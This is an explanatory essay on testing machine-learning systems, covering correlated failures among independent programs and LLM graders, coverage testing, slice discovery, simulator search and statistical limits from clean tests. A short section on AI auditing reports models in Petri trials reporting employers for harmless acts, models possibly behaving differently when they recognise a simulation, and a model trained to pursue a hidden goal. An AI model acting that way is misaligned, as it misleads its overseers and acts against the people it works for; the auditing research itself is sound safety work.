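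Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They had isolated the programmers in the same way, and some of the programmers were 3,000 miles apart. They argued that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and that the UCLA experiment had not tested whether failures were independent. A later NASA experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used 20 programs from four universities. That experiment, in which one of the critics took part, also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

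The reply is convincing on independence. The critics were right that the programs were small and that professionals might have made different mistakes, but Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to this one application. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates required in aviation.

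The experiment's subjects were programmers, so it is only indirect evidence about test designers. Knight and Leveson thought the two groups were likely to make the same errors. They cited a study of eight programs in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused programs to fail together.

### Making the teams use different methods

The Eckhardt and Lee result assumes that both teams come from the same pool and work in the same way. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to teams that must use different methods, A and B. Each method has its own θ, because conditions that are hard to think of with one method may be easy with the other. The formula becomes

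**chance that both overlook a condition = mean(θ_A) × mean(θ_B) + covariance(θ_A, θ_B)**

The covariance is positive if both methods tend to overlook the same conditions, and negative if each is good where the other is weak. When it is negative, the pair does better than it would if the methods were independent. The next table adds an invented method B to the earlier example.

| | Ordinary conditions (90%) | Conditions hard for A (10%) | All conditions |
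|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooked by a team using A | 5% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Overlooked by a team using B | 20% | 10% | 19% |
| Overlooked by two A teams | 0.25% | 64% | 6.6% |
| Overlooked by an A team and a B team | 1% | 8% | 1.7% |

If their misses were independent, a team using method A and a team using method B would both miss 2.4% of conditions, but they both miss only 1.7%. Method B is worse than A overall, yet it is more useful as a second opinion. Of 1,000 conditions, the first A team misses 125. Another A team would find about 59 of these, and a B team would find about 108. A company that hires its test team for the best overall record could easily choose the less useful team.

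A mixed pair always does at least as well as the average of an A pair and a B pair, because θ_A × θ_B cannot exceed (θ_A² + θ_B²) / 2. But it can do worse than two teams that both use the better method. No combination of teams will find a condition that everyone overlooks, whatever their method.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, apply both models to finding faults in a single program. Repeating one method gives diminishing returns, because the faults that remain tend to be those it is bad at finding. A different method may catch them, such as analysing the code instead of running tests. The researchers say better-than-independent results may be unlikely for separately written programs but are more plausible for fault-finding, where the necessary measurements also seem easier to make. They illustrate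 the model with data from a railway signalling application. The mathematics shows only that different methods can complement each other, so a company has to measure whether its own methods do.

### Language models that write, label and grade tests

Language models have made it easier to produce extra programs and testers. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun to experiment again with writing many programs from one specification. Developers also use language models to write test questions, label data and grade other models' answers. Asking one model for 1,000 test scenarios is like hiring the same team repeatedly. Using models from different companies helps only if the models make different mistakes.

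Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On the first, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the second, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

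Choosing another supplier helped only a little. On the first leaderboard, having the same developer raised agreement on errors by only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect. According to the regression, two models from different developers, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions that both got wrong. For one pair, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer, the figure was 99.9%, and the researchers knew of no public link between them.

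These figures probably overstate how alike the models are. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers would agree more often than chance. If the answer key itself is wrong, two models that know the right answer will count as sharing an error, and this would affect accurate models most. But Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that errors became more alike as models became more capable. They used a measure that corrects for accuracy:

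**similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)**

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would choose the same option. For two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions, it is 0.8² + 0.2² / 3, or about 65%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. The measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option. It uses the same kind of answer keys, so wrong keys could affect it too.

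Shared errors inflate the scores a grader gives. Suppose, using invented figures, that a grader answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks another model right whenever their answers match. The other model is right on 60 questions, and both are wrong on 16. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those 16, the grader marks about 10 wrong answers as right. It also marks 4 correct answers as wrong because its own answers to those questions were wrong. The model therefore scores about 66% instead of 60%. If their errors were independent and each picked at random among three wrong options, the score would be about 51%.

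When Kim and colleagues used models as graders in this way, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. It underrated more accurate models because it gave no credit for right answers to questions it would have got wrong itself. In a test of dangerous capabilities, such a grader can make a model look safer than it is, just as a faulty answer key can.

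In a more realistic test, Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from other models without an answer key. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B from the Chinese company Alibaba, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. The grading was therefore lenient for both models, but more so for the smaller Qwen model.

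Graders also favoured similar models from other developers. After the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy, the correlation between its grade and its similarity to the grader still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and was generally weaker for larger graders. Barring a model from grading itself or its own family is therefore not enough to prevent this bias.

Neither study measured what a model leaves out when it writes tests, though such omissions are closer to the wheelchair problem than wrong answers to exam questions are. Both also used models from 2025 or earlier, and the trend towards similar errors may not have continued. Still, a developer who wants to treat two models as separate testers needs evidence that their errors differ. Changing the prompt may not make them differ. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's answers remained too alike even with different prompts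 or more randomness in its output. They recommend checking every grader against correct answers, separately for each model it grades.

### Which differences between testers help

The strongest evidence is for testing on data from other sources. The pneumonia and COVID-19 networks relied on shortcuts that showed up in tests on images from another hospital but not in tests on held-out images from the original hospitals. Goel and colleagues found a related benefit in training, where a stronger model gained more from data labelled by a weaker one if the two models were less alike.

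The evidence for using separate instructions is more limited. A second labelling guide can reveal where definitions differ, but those differences do not show that the second guide includes groups missing from the first.

The evidence on testers from different professions and on users comes mainly from single cases, such as the radiologist who noticed the role of chest drains and the Uber test drivers who knew about jaywalkers. These cases make it plausible that people who know the work or the road notice different hazards, but neither included a comparison of mixed teams with ordinary ones. The Uber case also shows that a tester's knowledge helps only if it reaches the people who write the tests.

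Data from other regions clearly help, since the mapping systems lost accuracy in unfamiliar cities. There is less reason to expect testers to help merely because they live elsewhere. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked on opposite sides of the United States and still made the same mistakes, perhaps because they had learned the same geometry. It is reasonable to expect a tester from a city with snow and cycle rickshaws to bring knowledge that a Californian colleague lacks, but this is not an experimental result.

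Before it pays for a second full test, a company can check whether testers who differ from the designers would add useful conditions. Each group lists the conditions it would test without seeing the other groups' lists, and the company counts the relevant conditions that only one group named. If road-safety officers add 30 relevant conditions to the engineers' list and a second team of engineers adds 5, the officers are the better choice, even if their full list is shorter.

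## Searching for failures nobody listed

Comparing lists from different groups adds conditions to a test plan, but nobody can list a condition they have not thought of. Testers therefore also search for failures, for example by working through combinations of conditions mechanically, sorting a model's errors into groups, or paying people to make the model fail. The failures each method can find depend largely on what people must supply before the search begins.

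### Listing hazards and their combinations

A hazard analysis starts from a description of the system and produces a list of things that could go wrong. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) describes CV-HAZOP, a version for computer vision in which analysts pair each property of the scene or camera with a short guide word. Pairing "light source intensity" with "more", for example, suggests that bright objects may be overexposed. Engineers who use the same technique in chemical plants have additional guide words, such as "reverse" and "other than". For a pedestrian detector, the prompt "other than on foot" could lead an analyst to consider wheelchairs. But analysts must still think of the specific cases themselves, so one might think only of scooters and miss wheelchairs.

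Once the conditions have names, a program can check their combinations. The road-sign example from Hawkins and colleagues has 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations of sign, time of day, weather and degree of obstruction. A large company could collect an image of each. But adding ten more dimensions with only two values each, such as a clean or dirty lens, would bring the total to more than 17 million.

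Pairwise coverage reduces the number of tests needed by requiring only that every pair of values from two different dimensions appear together in at least one test. The road-sign example has 1,107 such pairs, and each image covers six of them. For instance, an image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning covers "40 mph and light rain", "light rain and half hidden", and four other pairs.

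| Every image set must include | Fewest images |
|---|---|
| Each single value | 43 |
| Each pair of values | 43 × 8 = 344 |
| Each combination of three values | At least 43 × 8 × 7 = 2,408 |
| Each combination of all four values | 16,856 |

The pairwise set needs at least 344 images because each of the 43 signs has to appear at each of the eight degrees of obstruction. Those 344 images are enough if the testers vary the time of day and the weather across them so that all the remaining pairs occur. They make up about 2% of the full set.

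The case for testing only small combinations of inputs comes from conventional software, where most faults depend on only a few inputs. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs could find more than 90% of failures. Testing pairs alone would find fewer, and failures in a learned model may not follow the same pattern.

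*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) measured what such shortcuts miss in models that answer questions about photographs. It used five kinds of image change, such as blur, and five kinds of text change, such as typing errors, each at four strengths, and tested all 400 image-text combinations on each of 1,500 questions. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family failed under at least one combination on 26% to 29% of the questions they had answered correctly under each change alone. One model still correctly answered "black" when the photograph was slightly blurred or a few letters in the question were garbled, but answered "brown" when both changes were made.

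Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 of the 400 combinations. A pairwise set, which covered every pair among the kinds and strengths of the two changes, exposed 53% to 57% of the affected Qwen questions. Running the strongest changes first exposed 65% to 68%. Running the combinations on which other models had failed most often exposed the most, about 80%.

Pairwise testing did poorly here because affected questions failed, on average, under fewer than ten of their 400 combinations. Overall, fewer than 0.6% of the answers to combined changes were wrong. Coverage also counts a pair as tested after a single image. If a model misreads 30% of half-hidden 40 mph signs, that one image has a 70% chance of missing the problem.

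A larger problem is that coverage measures only the dimensions somebody has named. Sahu and Carlan examined a network that marks railway tracks in images, using a public collection with labels for weather (sunny, rainy or cloudy) and for objects such as poles and fences. The images covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7%. But when they added artificial fog to the test images, the average overlap between the areas the network marked and the true ones fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. Fog did not affect the coverage figure because it was not one of the labels. Likewise, none of the 16,856 road-sign combinations includes a sticker on the sign.

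### Finding clusters of errors

Slice discovery starts from the errors a model has already made and looks for something they have in common. It might have found the missing chest drains in the X-ray study without a radiologist who happened to notice them. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, give a well-known method. It needs a trained model and a labelled set of test images, and works in three steps:

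1. A second network, trained on images together with their captions, converts each image into a list of numbers. Images with similar content get similar numbers.
2. A clustering algorithm groups images that have similar numbers, the same correct label and the same prediction from the model under test.
3. The second network also converts phrases into numbers, and the method describes each group with the phrase whose numbers are closest.

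The output is a set of groups with suggested names, such as "wheelchair". In the representative test of 10,000 people from earlier sections, the detector missed 20 wheelchair users and 10 other people. Successful clustering would put most of those 20 in one group, even though nobody had labelled the wheelchairs.

To measure how often this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases, each with a known group on which the model did badly. In some, they had made the group rare in the training data or correlated it with the label. Domino identified 36% of the known groups, while earlier methods identified at most 23%.

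Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, planted failures by mislabelling every training image of a chosen kind, such as images with both a square and a circle, so that the network learned to fail on that kind. With artificial images of simple shapes, they could verify that the network had no other weak groups. They then repeated the experiment with photographs. The table gives the average share of planted failures each method found.

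| Method | Artificial images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

Plumb and colleagues developed PlaneSpot themselves. The results on photographs were worse, even though the researchers used a more lenient definition of success there. All four methods found a smaller share of the planted failures when a model had several, and on photographs they all did worse when the condition was more specific, such as elephants with people instead of all zebras. Test plans are also likely to omit rare and specific conditions.

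Somebody still has to look at a group of images and work out what they have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computer-science students to do this for an object-recognition network. The students saw 20 images at a time and described the condition in which they thought the network failed. The researchers then collected other images that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its average for that object.

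| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. A description that fitted most of the images in a group was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted few. The three students who saw each group all agreed on what it showed in only a quarter of cases. A team that acts on such a description without testing it on new images could easily try to fix a problem that does not exist.

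Newer methods score better. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that first predict named concepts, such as a bird's size, and then use those concepts to choose a label. Errors in the concepts show why the final answer was wrong. On four datasets with known weak groups, 78% to 100% of the ten most typical images in the best-matching cluster belonged to the right group, compared with 44% to 75% for Domino on ordinary networks. The method also found that a network adding two handwritten digits systematically read some 3s on the right as 2s, a fault nobody had planted.

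This improvement requires somebody to supply the concepts, and Konforti and colleagues expect the method to do worse if the list is incomplete. Their score measures only how pure a cluster is, so a cluster of ten wheelchair users would score perfectly even if the method had left out another 40. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that researchers mostly report this kind of score because the share of a weak group that a method finds depends heavily on how the researchers match clusters to groups.

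No clustering method can find a group that is absent from the data. If the test set contains no wheelchair users, there are no errors on them to cluster. The same is true if it contains them but the annotators drew no boxes around them.

### Looking for confident mistakes

Many systems send a case to a person only when the model's confidence is low, so nobody checks the mistakes it makes with high confidence. Researchers call these mistakes "unknown unknowns".

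Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine*, turned the search for such mistakes into a paid game. Workers submit examples they expect a model to get wrong, and they earn more the more confident the model is in its wrong answer. They can bring in examples that nobody had collected, so the method can reach conditions missing from the test set. Attenberg and colleagues found that many of the mistakes came from regions of the data where the model was systematically wrong, so finding one confident mistake helps find others nearby. But the number of successful submissions is a poor guide to the number of separate problems, since a worker can use the same trick repeatedly.

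Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, use the same regularity to search unlabelled data. Their algorithm groups the model's confident predictions, has a person label a few examples, and then selects more examples for labelling from the groups where mistakes have turned up.

This could find many more mistakes with the same number of checks. Suppose a model has made 100,000 confident predictions and 500 are wrong. Checking 1,000 at random would find about five mistakes. Now suppose the algorithm divides the predictions into 50 groups of 2,000, and one group contains 400 of the mistakes. Checking ten predictions from each group takes 500 checks and has an 89% chance of finding at least one mistake in that group. If it does, and the algorithm uses the other 500 checks there, it would find about 100 more.

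The method saves nothing if the mistakes are spread evenly across the groups. Lakkaraju and colleagues explicitly assume that the mistakes come from systematic bias in the training data. Their method also searches only the data it is given, so unlike the paid game, it cannot add new kinds of examples.

*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines the two ideas. An algorithm first derives simple rules that approximate the model's confident predictions, and people then look for examples that fit a rule but have a different correct answer. A rule for a pedestrian detector might be "an upright shape on pale ground is a person", and a worker could submit a photograph of a signpost as a counterexample. The rules give people a clue about what the model relies on, but a short rule can leave out much of what a large network does.

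Google opened a similar search to the public in 2021. According to Android Police's *machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet discerning doughnuts from bagels* (2021), participants searched a public image collection for real photographs in 24 categories that models would confidently get wrong. Using only existing photographs kept the failures realistic but limited the search to one collection.

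### Changing inputs that should not matter

Testers can also take an ordinary example and alter it in a way that should not change the correct answer. A detector that finds a pedestrian in an image should still find her if the image is mirrored or slightly darker. They run the model on both versions and keep the pairs where the answers differ. This needs no new labels, so it can be done on millions of images. But it misses errors that occur in both versions. If the detector misses a wheelchair user in both the original image and its mirror image, the two answers agree and the test does not flag the error.

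The changes also have to be as harmless as the tester assumes. Wan and Wang asked two annotators to read 300 altered questions, and both judged that all of them had kept their meaning. When Wan and Wang reran the failed tests on the Qwen models, about 90% failed again, while only 0.3% to 0.6% of comparable passing answers changed. They also reviewed the most doubtful failures by hand and upheld 80% to 89%, which mattered because another language model had graded many of the answers.

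Sahu and Carlan organise such tests around types of defect, an approach they borrow from conventional software. The team picks a type of defect, such as missing weather conditions or sensitivity to sensor noise, and a measure that reveals it. It adds test data until the measure reaches a target, then checks the model's score on the new data. If the score falls, the new data have exposed a weakness. The team can then repeat this with another type of defect.

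Sahu and Carlan tried this on a network that recognises stop signs. It missed 3.3% of the signs in the original images. The data included no snowy conditions, and when they added artificial snow, the network missed 32.6%. A monitor that rejects unfamiliar images reduced the miss rate to 7.9% among the images it let through.

Noise tests resemble fault injection, in which engineers deliberately make part of a system fail to see how the rest responds. Random noise in the images reduced the railway network's overlap score from about 58% to under 5%. The network missed 98.3% of stop-sign images that a program had altered to activate unusual combinations of the network's internal units. Such a result matters for safety only if a camera could produce similar images. Sahu and Carlan recommend collecting real data for these tests, but they altered existing images because their resources were limited.

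### Searching a simulator

In a simulator, a program can use the results of each test to choose the next one. Suppose a test places a pedestrian at the kerb, and the car stops 3 metres short of her. The program changes her speed or starting time slightly, keeps the change if the gap shrinks, and repeats this until the car hits her or the program reaches its testing limit. The tester must supply a simulator, the ranges within which the program may vary the scene, and a requirement the car can violate. This kind of search works best on continuous quantities such as speed, so *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* pairs it with combination coverage for quantities with only a few values.

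A program that looks only for collisions will find some that no driver could avoid. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 12 metres to stop, even with no reaction time. If the simulated pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead, the car cannot stop in time. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call it a false rejection when a vehicle fails a test it could not have passed, and argue that many published methods produce such tests. The opposite mistake is a test that is too easy. If a car approaches a green light at a distance and speed that let it drive straight through, passing the test doesn't show whether it would have stopped for a red one.

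Li and colleagues also found that most of the eight openly available driving systems they examined behaved too inconsistently for testers to assume that a car which handles a difficult situation will handle an easier version of it. Testers usually make this assumption, but a car that stops for a pedestrian 20 metres away might hit one 30 metres away, and testers who run only the hardest cases would miss that failure.

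A simulator search can find dangerous timings and positions that nobody would have thought to combine, but only for objects the simulator contains. SMIRK's simulator had no wheelchair users in its listed catalogue, so a longer search would still not have included one.

### People and AI agents who try to provoke failures

On Dynabench, a platform that Facebook's AI researchers opened in 2020, people wrote examples meant to fool a language model. Writers saw the model's answer immediately and could keep trying until the model got one wrong. Other people then checked the successful examples, so that a badly worded question would not count as a model failure. Developers could train a new model on the collected examples and start another round against it.

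By 2025, AI companies were using language models to do much of this work. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, starts from a researcher's short description of a situation to explore. One model plays the user and simulates the tested model's tools, and a second scores the conversation. Researchers then read the transcripts with the most worrying scores. In an early trial on 14 models, some tried to report their supposed employer for wrongdoing even when the act was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Reading the transcripts matters because the scoring model can share the tested model's mistakes, and the tested model may behave differently if it recognises the simulation.

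Researchers have also tested auditors on models with planted faults. Earlier in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams who did not know about the goal to investigate the model. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. Anthropic later gave a similar task to an automated agent, which succeeded in 13% of its attempts. The success rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many attempts. A single automated audit that found nothing would therefore have been weak evidence that the model was sound.

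### Comparing the searches

| Method | What somebody must supply | Surprises it can produce | Main cost | Known misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination coverage | Named conditions and their levels | A failure under an unusual mix of named conditions | Collecting the images, which rises steeply beyond pairs | Unnamed conditions, and 43% to 47% of affected questions in Wan and Wang's pairwise tests |
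| Slice discovery | Labelled data that contain the failure | A weak group that nobody had labelled | People to interpret the groups and check them on new data | Groups absent from the data, and over half of planted failures in photographs |
| Search for confident mistakes | A way to get the correct answer to each candidate | A region where the model is confidently wrong | One human judgement per candidate | Scattered mistakes, and errors made with low confidence |
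| Input changes | A change that should not affect the answer | Dependence on a detail that should not matter | Low, because the tests need no new labels | Errors that occur before and after the change |
| Simulator search | A simulator and a requirement to violate | A dangerous timing or position | Building the simulator and running it many times | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| People and AI agents | Access to the model, and a way to recognise a failure | A situation that the collected data lack | High for people, lower for agents | Ideas the attackers lack, and failures the graders accept |

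The methods work better in combination. For the pedestrian detector, a hazard analysis could put wheelchairs on the list, or a paid worker could submit a photograph of a wheelchair user. The developers could then collect more such images, and clustering might show that the detector fails mainly when the wheelchair user approaches from the side. Clustering first would not have revealed this failure if the test set had no wheelchair users, because clustering only groups the images already in the set.

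### Why found failures give no failure rate

A search for failures selects examples the model got wrong, so the share of errors among them does not show how often the model fails. Plumb and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people. A clustering method that looks for errors may return only the other 10%, and a tester who sees that group would conclude that the model never recognises zebras photographed with people.

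To correct this, the tester needs the failure rate on photographs of zebras with people and the share of such photographs in operation, neither of which the search provides. The tester can estimate the failure rate from a random sample of these photographs, including those the model got right, and then weight it by their share in operation.

The number of failures found is also a poor measure of safety, because it depends on how much effort went into the search. If one team tests its detector for a week and finds 10 failures, while another tests its own for two months and finds 50, the second detector may still be the safer one.

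Even a complete search of a fixed set of conditions does not measure the failure rate that users would see. In Wan and Wang's tests, at least 26% of the Qwen questions that passed every change made on its own failed at least one of the 400 combinations, yet fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed. Both figures are correct for that set of tests, but the rate for users depends on how often they send combinations such as a blurred photograph with a mistyped question.

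A single verified failure can still be enough to show that a system violates a requirement. If a car must never accelerate towards a pedestrian it has detected, one reproducible case in realistic conditions shows a violation. But a system can miss once and still meet a requirement that allows 2 misses in 1,000, so the developers need to find out how common the condition that led to the miss is.

### When a search finds nothing

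An unsuccessful search is evidence of safety only to the extent that the search would have found a failure if there had been one. Write p for the probability, before the search, that the model has a serious failure of some kind, and r for the probability that the search would find it. If the search finds nothing, then

**chance that the failure is still there = p(1 − r) / (1 − p × r)**

Suppose a team puts the probability p that its detector has such a failure at 50%. The next table uses three of the rates that Plumb and colleagues measured for planted failures.

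| Method and images | Planted failures found (r) | Chance that the failure is still there |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow, photographs | 9% | 48% |
| Domino, photographs | 38% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot, artificial images | 88% | 11% |

A search with the weakest method barely changes the team's estimate. A team that has searched for three months and found nothing cannot tell which row applies to it unless it knows r.

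A company can estimate r by planting failures. It could train a second copy of its pedestrian detector without any images of people carrying umbrellas, confirm that the copy misses them, and give it to testers who don't know what is wrong with it. If the testers don't find the problem, a clean report from them on the real detector deserves little weight. Finding one planted failure is not enough to estimate r well. At 95% confidence, a search that found all of three planted failures could still have a true success rate as low as 37%, and one that found all of ten could have a rate as low as 74%.

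Planted failures may also be easier to find than natural ones. Plumb and colleagues planted theirs by mislabelling every image in a condition, which makes a network fail on nearly all images of that kind. They say it is an open question whether natural failures behave the same way. A detector that misses 40% of wheelchair users gives a clustering method a weaker signal than one that misses them all. Researchers can also plant only the failures they think of, so a success rate measured on planted failures may not apply to conditions nobody would think to plant.

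Failures discovered in past use avoid part of this problem because no tester chose them. A hospital could give searchers an old X-ray network that relied on chest drains, along with its original test images, and see whether they find the weakness. This works only if the searchers have not heard of the case, so the best-known examples are unsuitable for people who have read the literature and for language models trained on it.

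## What testing can bound, and what operation reveals

If testers draw cases at random from operation, instead of hunting for failures, and the system passes every case, they can calculate a limit that its true failure rate is probably below. The limit depends on the number of cases and applies only to the conditions that the test included. Evidence about other conditions has to come from the system's use.

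### The limit after a clean test

Suppose a detector has a true miss rate f and testers run n independent trials. The chance that it gets through all of them without a miss is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

**(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05**

For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f. Since −ln 0.05 is 2.996, the limit is very nearly

**upper limit = 3 / n**

To support a limit of 2 misses in 1,000, the detector therefore has to find 1,500 people in a row. A detector that misses 1 in 1,000, half the limit, would pass this test 22% of the time. Testers can give a good detector a better chance by running a larger test that allows a few misses, as long as they fix the number of misses allowed in advance.

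| Misses allowed | Upper limit | People needed to support 2 in 1,000 | Chance that a detector missing 1 in 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 1,500 | 22% |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 2,370 | 32% |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | 5,260 | 57% |
| 10 | 17.0 / n | 8,480 | 77% |

The trials must be independent. If 30,000 test images come from 30 street scenes, and the detector succeeds or fails on a whole scene at a time, the test contains only about 30 independent trials, and the limit is about 10% rather than 0.01%.

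### Billions of hours, millions of miles

Koopman and Wagner considered a fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, with a target of about one catastrophic computing failure every 1,000 days, or one per billion hours of driving. By the formula above, a test would need 3 billion hours without such a failure, which would take 1,000 cars running day and night about 340 years.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, makes the same calculation for road deaths. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take 12.5 years for a fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph around the clock. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only bounding it, would require about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion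 miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has nearly reached the smaller figure. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. At 25 mph, that is about 11 million hours, less than 0.4% of the 3 billion hours that Koopman and Wagner's target would require.

The mileage does not by itself meet Kalra and Paddock's standard either. Waymo does not report deaths separately, so its figures do not show that none occurred, and a single death would raise the required distance to 435 million miles. The company says it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes.

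The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of about 58. Over 271.3 million miles, 3 crashes give a 95% upper limit on the crash rate of about 2.9 per 100 million miles, compared with 21 for human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, and this category excludes crashes for which it could not obtain a police report, but it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation.

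Waymo's total also combines many software releases, whereas the formula assumes one unchanging system. The pooled figure is a fair record of what the fleet has done, but a fault introduced last month would barely affect it.

Some researchers object to counting miles as if nothing else were known about the car. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an online discussion of Kalra and Paddock's approach, points out that nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence beforehand. The more realistic question is how much the driving adds to that confidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car's true rate is either 0.2 or 3 deaths per 100 million miles. If engineers initially give the worse rate a 10% chance, 100 million miles without a death reduce that chance to 0.7%. If they start at 50%, it falls to 5.7%. The contributor concedes that strong claims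 remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on the initial confidence. A flawed test set can therefore distort this estimate too, if engineers base their initial confidence on its results.

Li and colleagues found that most of the eight open driving systems they tested could complete a manoeuvre from the start but fail it when started from a point along the way. They concluded that strong enough guarantees for the essential properties of such systems are currently impossible to obtain. Testers therefore can't rely on one result to predict another as a way to reduce the miles they need to drive with these systems.

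### Conditions missing from the test

Write u for the share of operation that takes place in conditions absent from the test. A clean test limits the failure rate in the remaining share, 1 − u, to 3/n. In the absent conditions, the system could fail every time. Weighting the two parts by their shares gives

**upper limit = u + (1 − u) × 3/n**

With u = 0.1% and n = 30,000, the limit is 0.11%, eleven times the 0.01% that the simple formula gives, and a larger test would hardly lower it.

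| Trials without a failure | Limit if no condition is missing | Limit if 0.1% of operation is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |

Assuming the detector fails every time in the absent conditions is pessimistic. If it missed 40% of people there, as it did with wheelchair users, those conditions would add 0.04 percentage points instead of 0.1. But the test provides no evidence that the 40% rate applies there, so a team that assumes a miss rate below 100% has to justify it in some other way.

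Rare failures in unfamiliar conditions can be enough to miss a very strict safety target, even if a system seldom meets those conditions. If a car failed catastrophically in one of every 1,000 hours spent in unfamiliar conditions, those failures alone would reach a limit of one per billion hours of driving once such conditions made up a millionth of its driving time.

Some conditions missing from the data are obvious. Waymo notes that the cities in its figures have no appreciable snowfall. If snow made up 2% of driving in a new city, u would be at least 2% there, and driving more miles in Phoenix would not reduce it.

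### Estimating the unseen share from surprises

Nobody can count the conditions that a test left out, but surprises in operation give a rough idea of how common those conditions are. The Good-Turing method, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking, estimates how common unseen things are from the number of things seen exactly once.

Suppose a fleet logs 2,000 surprising events, and reviewers sort them into 140 kinds, 60 of which occurred once. The estimated chance that the next event is of a new kind is

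**kinds seen once / events logged = 60 / 2,000 = 3%**

The reason is that 60 of the 2,000 events in the log are the only ones of their kind, so each of them would have been new if it had come last. The estimate doesn't depend on the total number of kinds, which is 140. If another 20 kinds occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% margin of about 1 percentage point either way.

The 3% is a share of surprising events, not of driving. If one in every 100 minutes of driving contains a logged surprise, new kinds of surprise account for about 0.03% of driving, or 0.04% at the top of the margin. A team whose test covers every logged kind could use 0.04% for u. Running 30,000 trials without a failure would then support a limit of about 0.05%.

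The method assumes that events are independent and that the mix of event types stays the same. One snowstorm could add 200 events of the same kind in a day, which lowers the estimate without giving the fleet 200 separate chances to meet something new. Moving to another city changes the mix, so the old log no longer applies.

The result also depends on how reviewers define a kind. If they count all pedestrians in unusual clothing as one kind, they will find fewer kinds that occurred only once than if they separate construction workers from people in carnival costumes. They need to define kinds by what could make the system behave differently, and apply those definitions consistently.

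A more serious problem is that the log contains only events that a person or an automated system detected. If a detector misses a wheelchair user with high confidence and the car passes her safely, nothing may trigger an entry, and the estimate is then too low. Reviewing a random sample of ordinary driving as well would give some idea of how many events are missing from the log.

### The long tail of rare surprises

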